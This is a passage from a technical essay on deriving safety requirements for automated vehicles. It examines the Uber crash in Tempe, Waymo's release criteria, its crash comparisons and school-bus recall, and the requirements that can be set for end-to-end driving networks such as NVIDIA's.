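| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | The history is lost again |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | The car still predicts no conflict |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | The car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering around her is no longer possible; the software holds back braking for one second |
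| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | An alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | The operator turns the wheel |
| 0 | | | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The car had slowed a little by then, mainly because its route included a right turn just ahead. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking roughly 2.2 seconds before impact. The sensors had detected Herzberg more than three seconds before that point. A correct prediction of her path would have been early enough even 2.5 seconds before impact.

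### Three faults, three requirements

The NTSB describes how the software behaved but doesn't give the wording of Uber's requirements, so the third column below is a reconstruction of the requirement the software in effect followed.

| Fault | General requirement | Derived requirement in effect | Derived requirement it needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No provision for jaywalkers | Take care to avoid hitting any pedestrian on any road, as Arizona law demands of drivers | Expect pedestrians to cross at crosswalks | Treat crossing the road as a possible goal of every pedestrian, wherever they are |
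| Predictions that depend on the class | Predict where road users will be, early enough to avoid them | Use the current class and the positions recorded since it last changed | Use all recorded positions, even if the class changes |
| Delayed braking | Brake when a collision threatens, but do not endanger others by braking hard for nothing | In an emergency, wait a second, then brake hard only if that will prevent the collision | Brake at once, even if that only softens the impact, and limit false alarms in other ways |

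The faults made each other worse. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the classification had briefly stayed the same, so the software used a tracking history. It still predicted that Herzberg would travel along the left lane, because that history covered only a few tenths of a second and the software gave vehicles and bicycles the goal of travelling along the road. A longer history would have shown her walking straight across the lanes, about 30 feet over the whole 5.6 seconds.

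### Why a detection score would not reveal the gap

Even if Uber's detector had been perfect and had labelled Herzberg a pedestrian from the start, the software would not have assigned her the goal of crossing the road. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software could predict a path from a pedestrian's observed velocity if the classification stayed the same, so a perfect detector might well have saved her. But it would not have helped someone standing at the kerb, about to step out, because a stationary person has no velocity to project. Recall and precision would be 100% in both cases, since neither measures how well the car predicts what a pedestrian will do next.

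The NTSB also attributes the wrong classifications partly to the lack of a crosswalk, without explaining how the location affected the classifier. Elsewhere the NTSB writes that the software could identify pedestrians but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking. If location did affect classification, a test set with pedestrians mainly at crosswalks would have hidden that problem too.

A hazard analysis can find the missing requirement without testing a detector. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2023) demonstrate this in *Risk Management Core* with an imaginary automated vehicle in a German town. Two of its rules are that a pedestrian near a crosswalk intends to use it and that the vehicle must then stop. The researchers assume that the vehicle follows its rules perfectly and ask whether it could still injure someone. If the pedestrian uses the crosswalk, the vehicle injures no one. If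 the pedestrian crosses some distance down the road, the condition "near crosswalk" is false, so the vehicle keeps its speed and hits the pedestrian. ISO 21448 classes such a gap as a specification insufficiency.

Salem and colleagues propose a requirement to detect the intention to cross more reliably, using the traffic situation as well as the pedestrian's position. As worded, the requirement applies only where the vehicle has detected a crosswalk, so it would probably not have covered Herzberg, who was 116 metres from one. The analysis has to be repeated for scenes without a crosswalk. Salem and colleagues also acknowledge that they do not address whether their list of scenarios is complete.

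Crash statistics would have put this scenario near the top of any such list. *Pedestrian Behavior Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles during Unmarked Midblock Multilane Crossings* (2023) cites a federal figure that 75% of crashes that kill or injure pedestrians happen midblock (between intersections). Local statistics would have been misleading, because that stretch of Mill Avenue had no recorded pedestrian deaths or injuries in ten years. Inspecting the site might have helped more, because the central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, as well as signs telling people not to cross.

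Uber already knew about jaywalkers. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they met people crossing midblock. In training, operators practised watching for jaywalkers on a closed course with motorised dummies. Uber had therefore trained its operators for the hazard without including it in the software's requirements. It could have tested the software in the same exercise, with a dummy far from any crosswalk. In some runs the dummy would need to stand still and then step out, because the software might cope with one that walks steadily.

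### Braking too late or braking for nothing

Uber delayed braking for one second because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. SMIRK's developers had to balance the same two risks, missing pedestrians and ghost braking. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not report whether unexpected braking caused any of these collisions, and it gives no false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot judge how much the delay improved safety.

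During that second, the software was meant to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was meant to take over, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. In the simpler driver model in UN Regulation 157, a driver takes 1.15 seconds to notice a risk and start braking, so even a careful driver who first noticed the danger at that moment would have reacted too late.

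After the delay, if full braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent the collision, the car would only slow down gently. This rule is harder to defend than the delay. False alarms are a reason to wait for confirmation, but by then the software had already had a second to confirm the hazard. The NTSB accepts that a brief delay may be reasonable in a system under development, but concludes that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk.

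Removing the delay alone would have helped only modestly. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of 8.4 m/s², which is above the software's limit but just within the 9 m/s² that police measured for this car and road. If the software had braked immediately under its existing limits, the car would still have reached the point of impact at about 31 mph. If its braking could have increased four times as fast, as Uber later allowed, the speed there would have been about 22 mph. Both figures ignore any lag in the brakes.

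The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. Uber said this was to reduce "the potential for erratic behavior", according to Fortune's (2018) article on the preliminary findings. The final report gives two technical reasons: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's.

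Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and found that its system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, which makes the exact figures doubtful. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a test track with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. This is fairly good evidence that a car could have recognised Herzberg almost as late as Uber's software did and still saved her, if it had braked hard at once.

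### The operator as a safety measure

Uber had in effect allocated the requirement to handle these emergencies to the operator, who was watching a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds.

The NTSB names the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It calculates that an attentive operator could have stopped in time by starting to brake fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend before the crash site. That limit looks too strict, because the NTSB seems to subtract the whole 2.1 seconds the car takes to stop, and a braking car covers only half the distance it would at constant speed. Using the NTSB's figures for speed and braking, the operator had about 2.7 seconds to start braking, which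 strengthens the NTSB's conclusion that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

Relying on the operator was not necessarily a sound requirement. People are poor at monitoring automation, and they get worse as it fails less often, a tendency known as automation complacency. This operator had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine of them. In autumn 2017 it removed the second employee from each car, which left nobody else on board to notice a distracted operator.

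The NTSB traces these decisions to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, without experience in safety management. As a result, nobody was clearly responsible for comparing the software's limitations with what the operators were expected to do. The NTSB also lists as contributing factors Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test with an operator on board.

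The legal consequences fell mainly on the operator. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, record that she pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable and the company settled with the victim's family out of court. Their diagrams link each person's or organisation's tasks to the tasks that depended on them. Weak risk analysis led to a late warning, which left more for the operator to do. Ryan and colleagues concede that judging how much each party contributed may be highly subjective, and they drew their diagrams with knowledge of the outcome. Even so, drawing such a diagram before testing could have prompted Uber to ask what would happen if the operator looked away.

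### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It reported changes that correspond closely to the three faults:

- **Jaywalkers:** the software can assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing anywhere.
- **Prediction:** it keeps an object's earlier positions when the class changes.
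- **Braking:** it no longer waits, brakes hard even if that only reduces the impact, and can increase its braking by 20 m/s² each second instead of 5.

Volvo's emergency braking system now stays enabled, because Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which system's commands take priority. Uber also put a second employee back in each car, installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and set up a separate safety department. The NTSB welcomed these steps but recommended that Uber finish building a full safety management system, which Uber expected to take until 2024.

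Uber replayed the crash data through its September 2018 software. The company reported that the new version correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian from 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber ran this test itself, on the case it had most reason to fix. Because the new software classified her correctly, the replay does not show whether it would have worked if its classification of her had kept changing.

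Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but only at speeds up to 25 mph. A car at that speed can stop in less than a third of the distance it needs at 45 mph, so the software can observe an object for longer before it has to brake. The result does not show that Uber could have safely removed the delay at the speeds it drove in Tempe.

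## Waymo's release criteria, crash record and school buses

The NTSB found that Uber had no formal safety plan for its self-driving cars. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has published the criteria it applies before releasing new software. It also regularly compares its crashes with those of human drivers, and by that comparison its cars are much safer. But in autumn 2025 its cars began to drive past stopped school buses, which is illegal, and some still did after Waymo changed the software to prevent it.

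### Twelve criteria for a new release

Waymo's general requirement is the absence of unreasonable risk, as in the ISO standards. Its staff began to break this requirement down in a safety-case paper, *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023). *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve acceptance criteria.

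| Criterion | What Waymo examines | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have finished the hazard analyses and verified the resulting requirements | Count of finished work, judgement of its quality |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible and how harmful attacks would be | Judgement |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests, and the risk from those that have not | Tests, judgement |
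| Collision avoidance testing | How well the software handles conflicts that other road users start | Scenario tests |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity | Count, partly from simulation |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slowing and stranded cars | Count |
| Rules of the road | Scores in scenarios, rates of violations, a sample of single events | Scenario tests, count, judgement |
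| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Judgement of results from all the criteria |
| High severity | Coverage of scenarios that could cause serious injury, and performance in them | Scenario tests, judgement |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible harm from each reported bug, and whether staff have dealt with it | Judgement, count |
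| Risk management | Risks from missing or weak requirements, and whether staff resolve them on time | Judgement, count |
| Field safety | New risks that appear in service | Monitoring, judgement |

In collision avoidance testing, Waymo compares its software with a benchmark such as a model of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the conflict. Waymo marks the software positive, neutral or negative in each scenario, but decides whether it passes for a group of scenarios as a whole. The software could do worse than the model in five out of 100 cut-ins and still pass the group if it did better in enough of the others.

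The duty to stop for a school bus falls under the rules of the road. Waymo's staff identify and interpret the applicable traffic laws, then turn them into testable requirements. The software must reach a minimum score in each group of scenarios. For the behaviours Waymo prioritises, staff also compare the software's predicted performance with a target, which they can state per mile or per encounter.

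Each of the twelve criteria has an owner, who recommends a target and reports how the release performed. A committee of senior managers weighs the reports and makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board has no formula, because Favarò and colleagues consider it impossible at present to add up such different risks numerically. No criterion takes priority over the others. One failed indicator seldom determines the decision, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments. The board can also approve a release with limits, such as excluding some weather, introducing the software gradually or capping the miles driven in each city.

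Favarò and colleagues give no targets, arguing that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. Other Waymo publications explain how the company sets some targets. An outsider can't tell from the criteria alone how many traffic violations the board would tolerate in a release forecast to have very few crashes. The owners, the committee, the board and the reviewers of the safety case are all part of the company. The journal version, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, 2026), keeps the same twelve criteria.

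According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company applies the criteria to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicle types. It then uses crash data from the road to check whether its predictions were right.

### 271 million miles

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026. The table includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

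| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from average local drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. For example, Waymo reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than expected at the human rate, a 94.8% reduction, which implies 58 expected crashes and three actual ones. The intervals treat Waymo's crashes as independent random events and the human rate as exact, so they account for chance variation in Waymo's crash count but not for errors in the comparison.

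Results for a single city can be much weaker evidence. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but average drivers would have had only about two in the 8.6 million miles its cars drove there. A fleet exactly as safe as those drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

The reduction also varies by crash type. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected.

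Waymo builds the human benchmark as follows:

1. It takes police-reported crashes and total miles driven from the counties where it operates, for passenger vehicles on surface streets.
2. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. The average crash in police data involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.
3. It raises the number of injury crashes to allow for the 32% that people don't report to the police.
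4. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because crash rates are generally higher in dense areas.

Without the third step, the expected number of injury crashes falls from 1,024 to about 696, but the reduction falls only from 82% to 74%. The method has passed peer review. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the most recent journal comparison, by Kusano and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles and eleven groups of crash types.

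### An outside check, and the objections

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, handled unreported crashes differently. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving highly automated cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. This filter removed most of the minor scrapes that companies must report but human drivers usually don't.

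By this count, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers in the same areas between 2021 and 2024. Carrier Management (2026) reports 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles. At the human rate, the same distance would have produced about 200. The coding is subjective, but the researchers would have had to wrongly dismiss about 136 Waymo crashes to hide a human-level rate. They also found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Most of the remaining front-to-rear crashes therefore probably involve another vehicle hitting the Waymo from behind.

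The IIHS and Waymo comparisons with human drivers differ most in Austin. IIHS found 4% more crashes there, though from a small sample, while Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer crashes and Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The comparisons measure different outcomes over different periods. IIHS also used the average human crash rate for the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the streets its cars use, where people crash more. These differences probably explain part of the gap in both cities, but how much is unclear.

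Teoh and colleagues had to use Waymo's own mileage figures, because no federal rule requires companies to report mileage and only Waymo publishes enough of it. Waymo responds to doubts about its data by publishing its mileage and a list of the crash reports it used, so others can repeat the calculation. Outside researchers can check the crashes against federal records, but not the mileage.

Another objection, raised by Streetsblog USA (2026) when the IIHS study came out, is that the average driver is too low a standard. Beating the average does not show that a car drives like the competent and careful human driver described in the UN rules. Waymo answers that the comparison measures the effect of its cars on traffic as it exists now, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It uses the attentive-driver model in its scenario tests instead.

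Insurance claims allow a somewhat stricter comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises results from 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all drivers. They were still 90% lower than for those driving the newest cars, which have better safety equipment, so newer cars account for little of the difference.

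Quartz (2026) also reports the criticism that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The human benchmark comes from the same cities, so the restriction doesn't make the comparison unfair, but it does mean the result can't be applied to country roads or snow.

Together, these findings are strong evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer injury crashes than average drivers on the streets where they operate. The exact percentage is less certain than the narrow intervals suggest.

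### The duty to stop for a school bus

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm that swings out while children get on or off. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop when they see these signals and remain stopped. This rule is easier to turn into a software requirement than "drive carefully" is. The vehicle must stop and not move until the signals are off.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how, on 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator came out of a side street in Atlanta and came upon a school bus that was letting children off. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, passed close to the children and drove away along the other side, past the stop arm. The agency opened an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought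 similar incidents had probably already happened.

Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter the school district sent to Waymo on 20 November, reported 19 violations in Austin since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. Schools in Atlanta recorded six violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

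### Two requirements in conflict

Waymo gave the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers must submit. The software had to keep the car stationary for a school bus with its signals on. It also had a feature to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. Both requirements are sensible, and for some time they caused no known problems together.

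Then Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The new version, dated 20 August 2025, reached most of the fleet in mid-September. It sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus it had stopped for, or another priority vehicle, so the car moved off. Neither the rule about blocking other vehicles nor the rule about school buses had changed. A better score for the prediction software on its own would not have revealed the problem, because the fault was in how the rest of the system responded to a particular prediction.

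Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. All affected cars had it by 17 November. They no longer prioritize moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

Topka (2025), head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo on 24 November (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*) to ask whether the company had stopped driving during school hours and whether it would file a recall for the fix. On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the matter, including figures on how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided on a recall. The company filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. It had linked 12 citations to the fault and knew of no collisions.

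### Violations after the fix

The Austin letter says that five violations came after Waymo gave its assurance on 5 November that software updates were in place. The update did not reach every car until 17 November, so some of those violations may not count against the fix. But Austin officials also pointed to at least three incidents after the rollout was complete (The Washington Times, 2025).

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) uses video to reconstruct an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. At about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction on an undivided road and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past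 while the bus's stop arms were still out.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but the known sequence differs from the fault in the recall because the car waited until a remote assistant wrongly told it that there was no active bus. A rule that puts the bus ahead of other traffic can't help once the system has accepted that answer. In effect, Waymo had left the remote assistant to recognise the bus's signals, much as Uber had left emergencies to its operator. Waymo could instead require the car to stay put whenever its own cameras still show a stop arm, or require a second person to confirm a "No". The first rule would need a reliable stop-arm detector, and the second would keep more cars waiting behind parked buses.

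The car was driving during hours that the school district had asked Waymo to avoid, so any pause had ended by then.

Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning. Waymo has argued from the start that its cars do better than human drivers around school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its November update had achieved this, and its chief safety officer repeated the point in January, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). That may be true, but the legal duty to stop for a school bus does not depend on how the average driver behaves.

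The NTSB's investigation is still open. Audacy reported that it now includes another violation in Austin, on 25 March 2026. The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected a final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened in January 2026.

NHTSA, which does have enforcement powers, closed its first school bus investigation and opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. The query will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) dates the query to 6 November 2026 and reports that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

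NHTSA says that most of the incidents it identified happened after the fix. This shows that the problem continued, but not that the fix did nothing, because the faulty software was in wide use for about two months and the period since the fix is much longer. If, for example, there had been 20 incidents in nine weeks before the fix and 25 in 36 school weeks after it, more than half would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have dropped by almost 70%. NHTSA would need the number of encounters with stopped buses in each period to measure the change properly.

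### Why the crash rate did not move

None of the reported violations ended in a collision, so none appears in the crash comparison. More violations would not have changed the crash figures unless one led to a collision, such as a car hitting a child.

The lack of collisions is also weak evidence that passing a bus is safe. With 25 violations and no collisions, the chance of a collision per violation could still be as high as about 11% at 95% confidence. Waymo points out that the sensors and software for avoiding people kept working while the cars drove past. That is a better argument than the lack of collisions, though a child can step out from behind a bus with very little warning.

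Violations per mile can also mislead, because most miles have no school bus in them. If the 25 violations in Austin and Atlanta all happened in the 13 weeks up to the school district's letter, the fleet had about one per million miles. At that rate, a car fails in 1% of encounters if it meets a stopped bus once every 10,000 miles, and in 10% if it meets one every 100,000 miles. The recall report doesn't give the number of buses the cars met. For a duty that applies only in a rare situation, a target per encounter is much more informative than a target per mile, and Waymo's criteria allow either.

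A serious argument can still be made for judging the fleet by its totals. At the rates Waymo reports, its cars have about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than average drivers. Grounding the fleet for the eight weeks it took to correct the software would have eliminated about 16 million miles of its driving. Had average drivers driven those miles, there would have been about 50 more injury crashes, which is hard to justify over violations that hurt nobody.

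This argument is a reason not to ground the fleet, but it doesn't rule out a smaller restriction. The Safety Board can limit where, when and how much the cars drive, and a pause at school hours in two cities would have kept most of the benefit. The crash total is the wrong figure for that decision because it is nearly the same with or without the restriction.

### Averages and minimum requirements

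The August software presumably passed Waymo's review under the twelve release criteria despite its fault, and Waymo has not said why. One possible reason is that a score for a group of scenarios can hide a failure in one of them, as mean average precision could hide a failure to detect stop signs. Another is that the board weighs all twelve criteria together, so good results on some can make up for a poor result on another.

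Favarò and colleagues argue that a developer needs both overall rates and evidence about single events, and their list of criteria includes both. But they say that no criterion acts as a formal gate, which is a condition that a release must meet whatever its other results. Remaining stopped for a school bus in every test would be one such gate.

If Waymo made each of the many duties in traffic law an absolute condition for release, it might never release anything, including software that would prevent injuries. Tests also cannot establish a failure rate of zero. A workable release gate would set a minimum success rate per encounter for the few duties that protect people who rely on cars to stop. To show a success rate of at least 99.9% with 95% confidence, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a failure. It could not wait for that many real school buses before each release,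 so most of the encounters would have to be simulated. They would have to include buses that stay stopped for a long time while traffic builds up behind the car.

The fleet's total is even less useful as evidence about a particular release, because it includes miles driven by older software. The software with the school-bus fault drove about 18 million miles between mid-September and mid-November 2025. Even with no serious-injury crashes, that distance would show with 95% confidence only that its rate was below 0.17 per million miles, compared with a human rate of 0.21. Most of the confidence in any new release therefore comes from the record of older versions and the assumption that the change did no harm, an assumption that was wrong in this case.

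### What the data leave out

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a related weakness, the loss of detail in operational data. In its example, a monitor in an automated car either allows a planned movement or intervenes. It can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by allowing a dangerous movement. In an invented log of 50,000 decisions, it makes each error twice. If the log records only "four failures", the assessor can't tell whether the monitor allowed a dangerous movement four times or never.

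Salako and Muhammad find that assessors who assume the worst about the missing details can still end up with more confidence in the software than the full data would justify.

Their mathematics concerns a single yes-or-no decision, not a fleet's crash record, and assumes that decisions are independent, which they admit is only approximately true. It does not cast doubt on Waymo's crash reduction, but it applies more directly to the question put to the remote assistant. A wrong "Yes" makes the car block the road for a while, whereas a wrong "No" makes it pass children. The assistants' overall accuracy would not distinguish between these errors.

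A count of school-bus violations alone has the same defect, because it combines cars that moved to get out of the way with cars that followed wrong advice. A fix can eliminate the first kind of violation without affecting the second.

### From incident to new requirement

Two of Waymo's criteria, risk management and field safety, are meant to turn experience on the road into requirements. In risk management, staff compare what the car did with what it should have done, looking for requirements that are missing or too weak. In field safety, they watch for new dangers and can suspend part or all of the service.

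In two further recalls in 2026, one over standing water and one over construction zones, Waymo acted in a different order than in the school-bus case. According to NHTSA's notices, it imposed limits while it was still working on the software.

| Behaviour | Limit in the meantime | Change to the software |
|---|---|---|
| Moves off while a school bus still has its signals on | None mentioned in the recall report | Staying stopped takes priority over not blocking other vehicles |
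| Slows, then drives into standing water on faster roads | Tighter weather limits and updated maps | In development at the time of the notice |
| Enters a closed freeway construction zone and continues at speed | Restrictions on freeway driving | Recognise construction zones and avoid entering them |

A limit of this kind is also a derived requirement, but it applies to the ODD instead of the software. It takes effect quickly and works even if no one has found the cause. It would have suited the school bus problem well, since the buses run at known hours.

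The new software requirements are mostly narrow, each fitted to the behaviour that led to it. On 30 November 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported recalls of all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police officers' hand signals. The causes may be unrelated to the earlier ones, but a car that leaves too soon after stopping for an officer makes the same mistake as one that does so after stopping for a school bus. After the first school-bus cases, Waymo could have derived a broader requirement that a car stopped for a person or vehicle with the authority to stop traffic must wait until it is released. Tests for that requirement would have included police officers and crossing guards as well as buses.

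## End-to-end driving networks

Waymo could trace its school-bus fault to a change in the part of its software that predicts what other road users will do. An end-to-end driving system has no such parts; the chipmaker NVIDIA describes it as a single model that takes in sensor data and produces the car's path. The network may well represent a pedestrian somewhere in its internal calculations, but it has no separate detector that a developer could require to find the pedestrian in four frames out of five.

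Developers can still derive some requirements for an end-to-end network, such as limits on its response time and requirements for its training data. If the network learns by imitating human drivers, for example, the recordings should leave out people who drive past stopped school buses. But developers lose the intermediate step of turning a vehicle-level goal into a minimum recall or a maximum position error for one component.

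### What separate components make possible

Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, has the older, modular design. Separate software for each type of sensor detects, classifies and tracks obstacles, and another component combines the results, as *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) explains. Its network for laser scans is a modified version of PointPillars, the detector in the Waterloo stopped-car example.

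*Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022) documents a safety assessment of Apollo 7.0 for a 3.4 km stretch of Dutch highway. The researchers described the ODD, analysed the hazards, set safety goals and then used fault trees, which trace an unwanted event to the component failures that could cause it. For a collision with the car ahead, one branch might end in a laser-scan network that misses the car, and another in a fusion step that discards the detection. Each branch can lead to a requirement for the component involved.

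The researchers derived 58 safety requirements and found that Apollo's design fulfilled 38 of them, but it did not fulfill most of those specific to machine learning. They assessed the design rather than the running software, so "fulfilled" means only that they found a suitable design decision in Apollo's published material. The 20 unfulfilled requirements still give the developers specific problems to fix.

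Separate components also help testers explain crashes. In a simulation from *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), Apollo detected a pedestrian, lost them for a few frames, and planned a new path as if nobody were there. By the time it detected the pedestrian again, it was too late to avoid a collision. The testers could work this out because Apollo's perception software passes a list of obstacles to its planning software. If an end-to-end network had hit the same pedestrian, the testers would have had only the sensor data and the path. They could not have told directly whether the network had missed the pedestrian or had detected them and planned badly, so the fault tree would have stopped at "the network produced a dangerous path".

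### NVIDIA's two driving systems in one car

NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software has two stacks, or complete sets of driving software. The end-to-end stack does the core driving. According to NVIDIA, a classical stack runs in parallel and adds redundancy and guardrails. NVIDIA calls this a "dual-stack architecture" and planned to launch the software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA in the United States in 2026.

The end-to-end stack uses Alpamayo, a family of vision-language-action models. The first, Alpamayo 1, has 10 billion parameters. In an interview reproduced in TechYes' *Nvidia autonomous vehicle xinzhou wu interview*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the car also needs the classical stack because, although Alpamayo is smart, "we don't know what it can't do". Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that he also listed a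 "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts.

NVIDIA's descriptions don't include a full allocation of requirements, so the last column below is an inference.

| Part | Its job | Requirements it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end network | Proposes a path | Vehicle behaviour, response time, training data |
| Classical stack | Detects road users and plans a path by explicit rules | Detection rates, minimum distances, traffic rules |
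| Policy and safety evaluator | Presumably decides which path the car follows | Reject dangerous paths, and seldom reject good ones |
| Driver | Watches the road and takes over | Correct what the software gets wrong |

Sources disagree on whether the car runs Alpamayo itself. NVIDIA's product page describes Alpamayo as deployed in the end-to-end stack, but Converge Digest's *NVIDIA aligns open reasoning models and DRIVE Hyperion* reports that it serves as a teacher for other models and does not run directly in vehicles. If the car runs a model trained to imitate Alpamayo, developers have to test that model, because it may not reproduce all of Alpamayo's behavior.

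The driver's row matters because the CLA's system is Level 2, so a person must supervise it. In the ISO 26262 ratings that Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce, a hazard in the highest severity class, in a situation that arises often, is rated B if the driver can control it easily, C if drivers normally can, and D if it is difficult or impossible to control. Removing the driver can therefore raise the requirements on the software even if the network stays the same.

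On 16 October 2026, Mercedes and NVIDIA extended their partnership to include Level 4 limousines, which need no driver within their operational design domain (Zurvas, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines*). A week later, none of the European projects based on NVIDIA's hardware was yet running as a full commercial service, according to Potter in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*.

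### Requirements on behaviour alone

One answer to the missing detector is to do without requirements for it and test only what the car does. NVIDIA's staff describe how in Topan, Anand and colleagues, in *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*. Halos is the company's name for its safety programme. One of their illustrative requirements is for a Level 2 system to avoid collisions that may cause serious injury when it crosses an intersection without a protected signal. They test it as follows:

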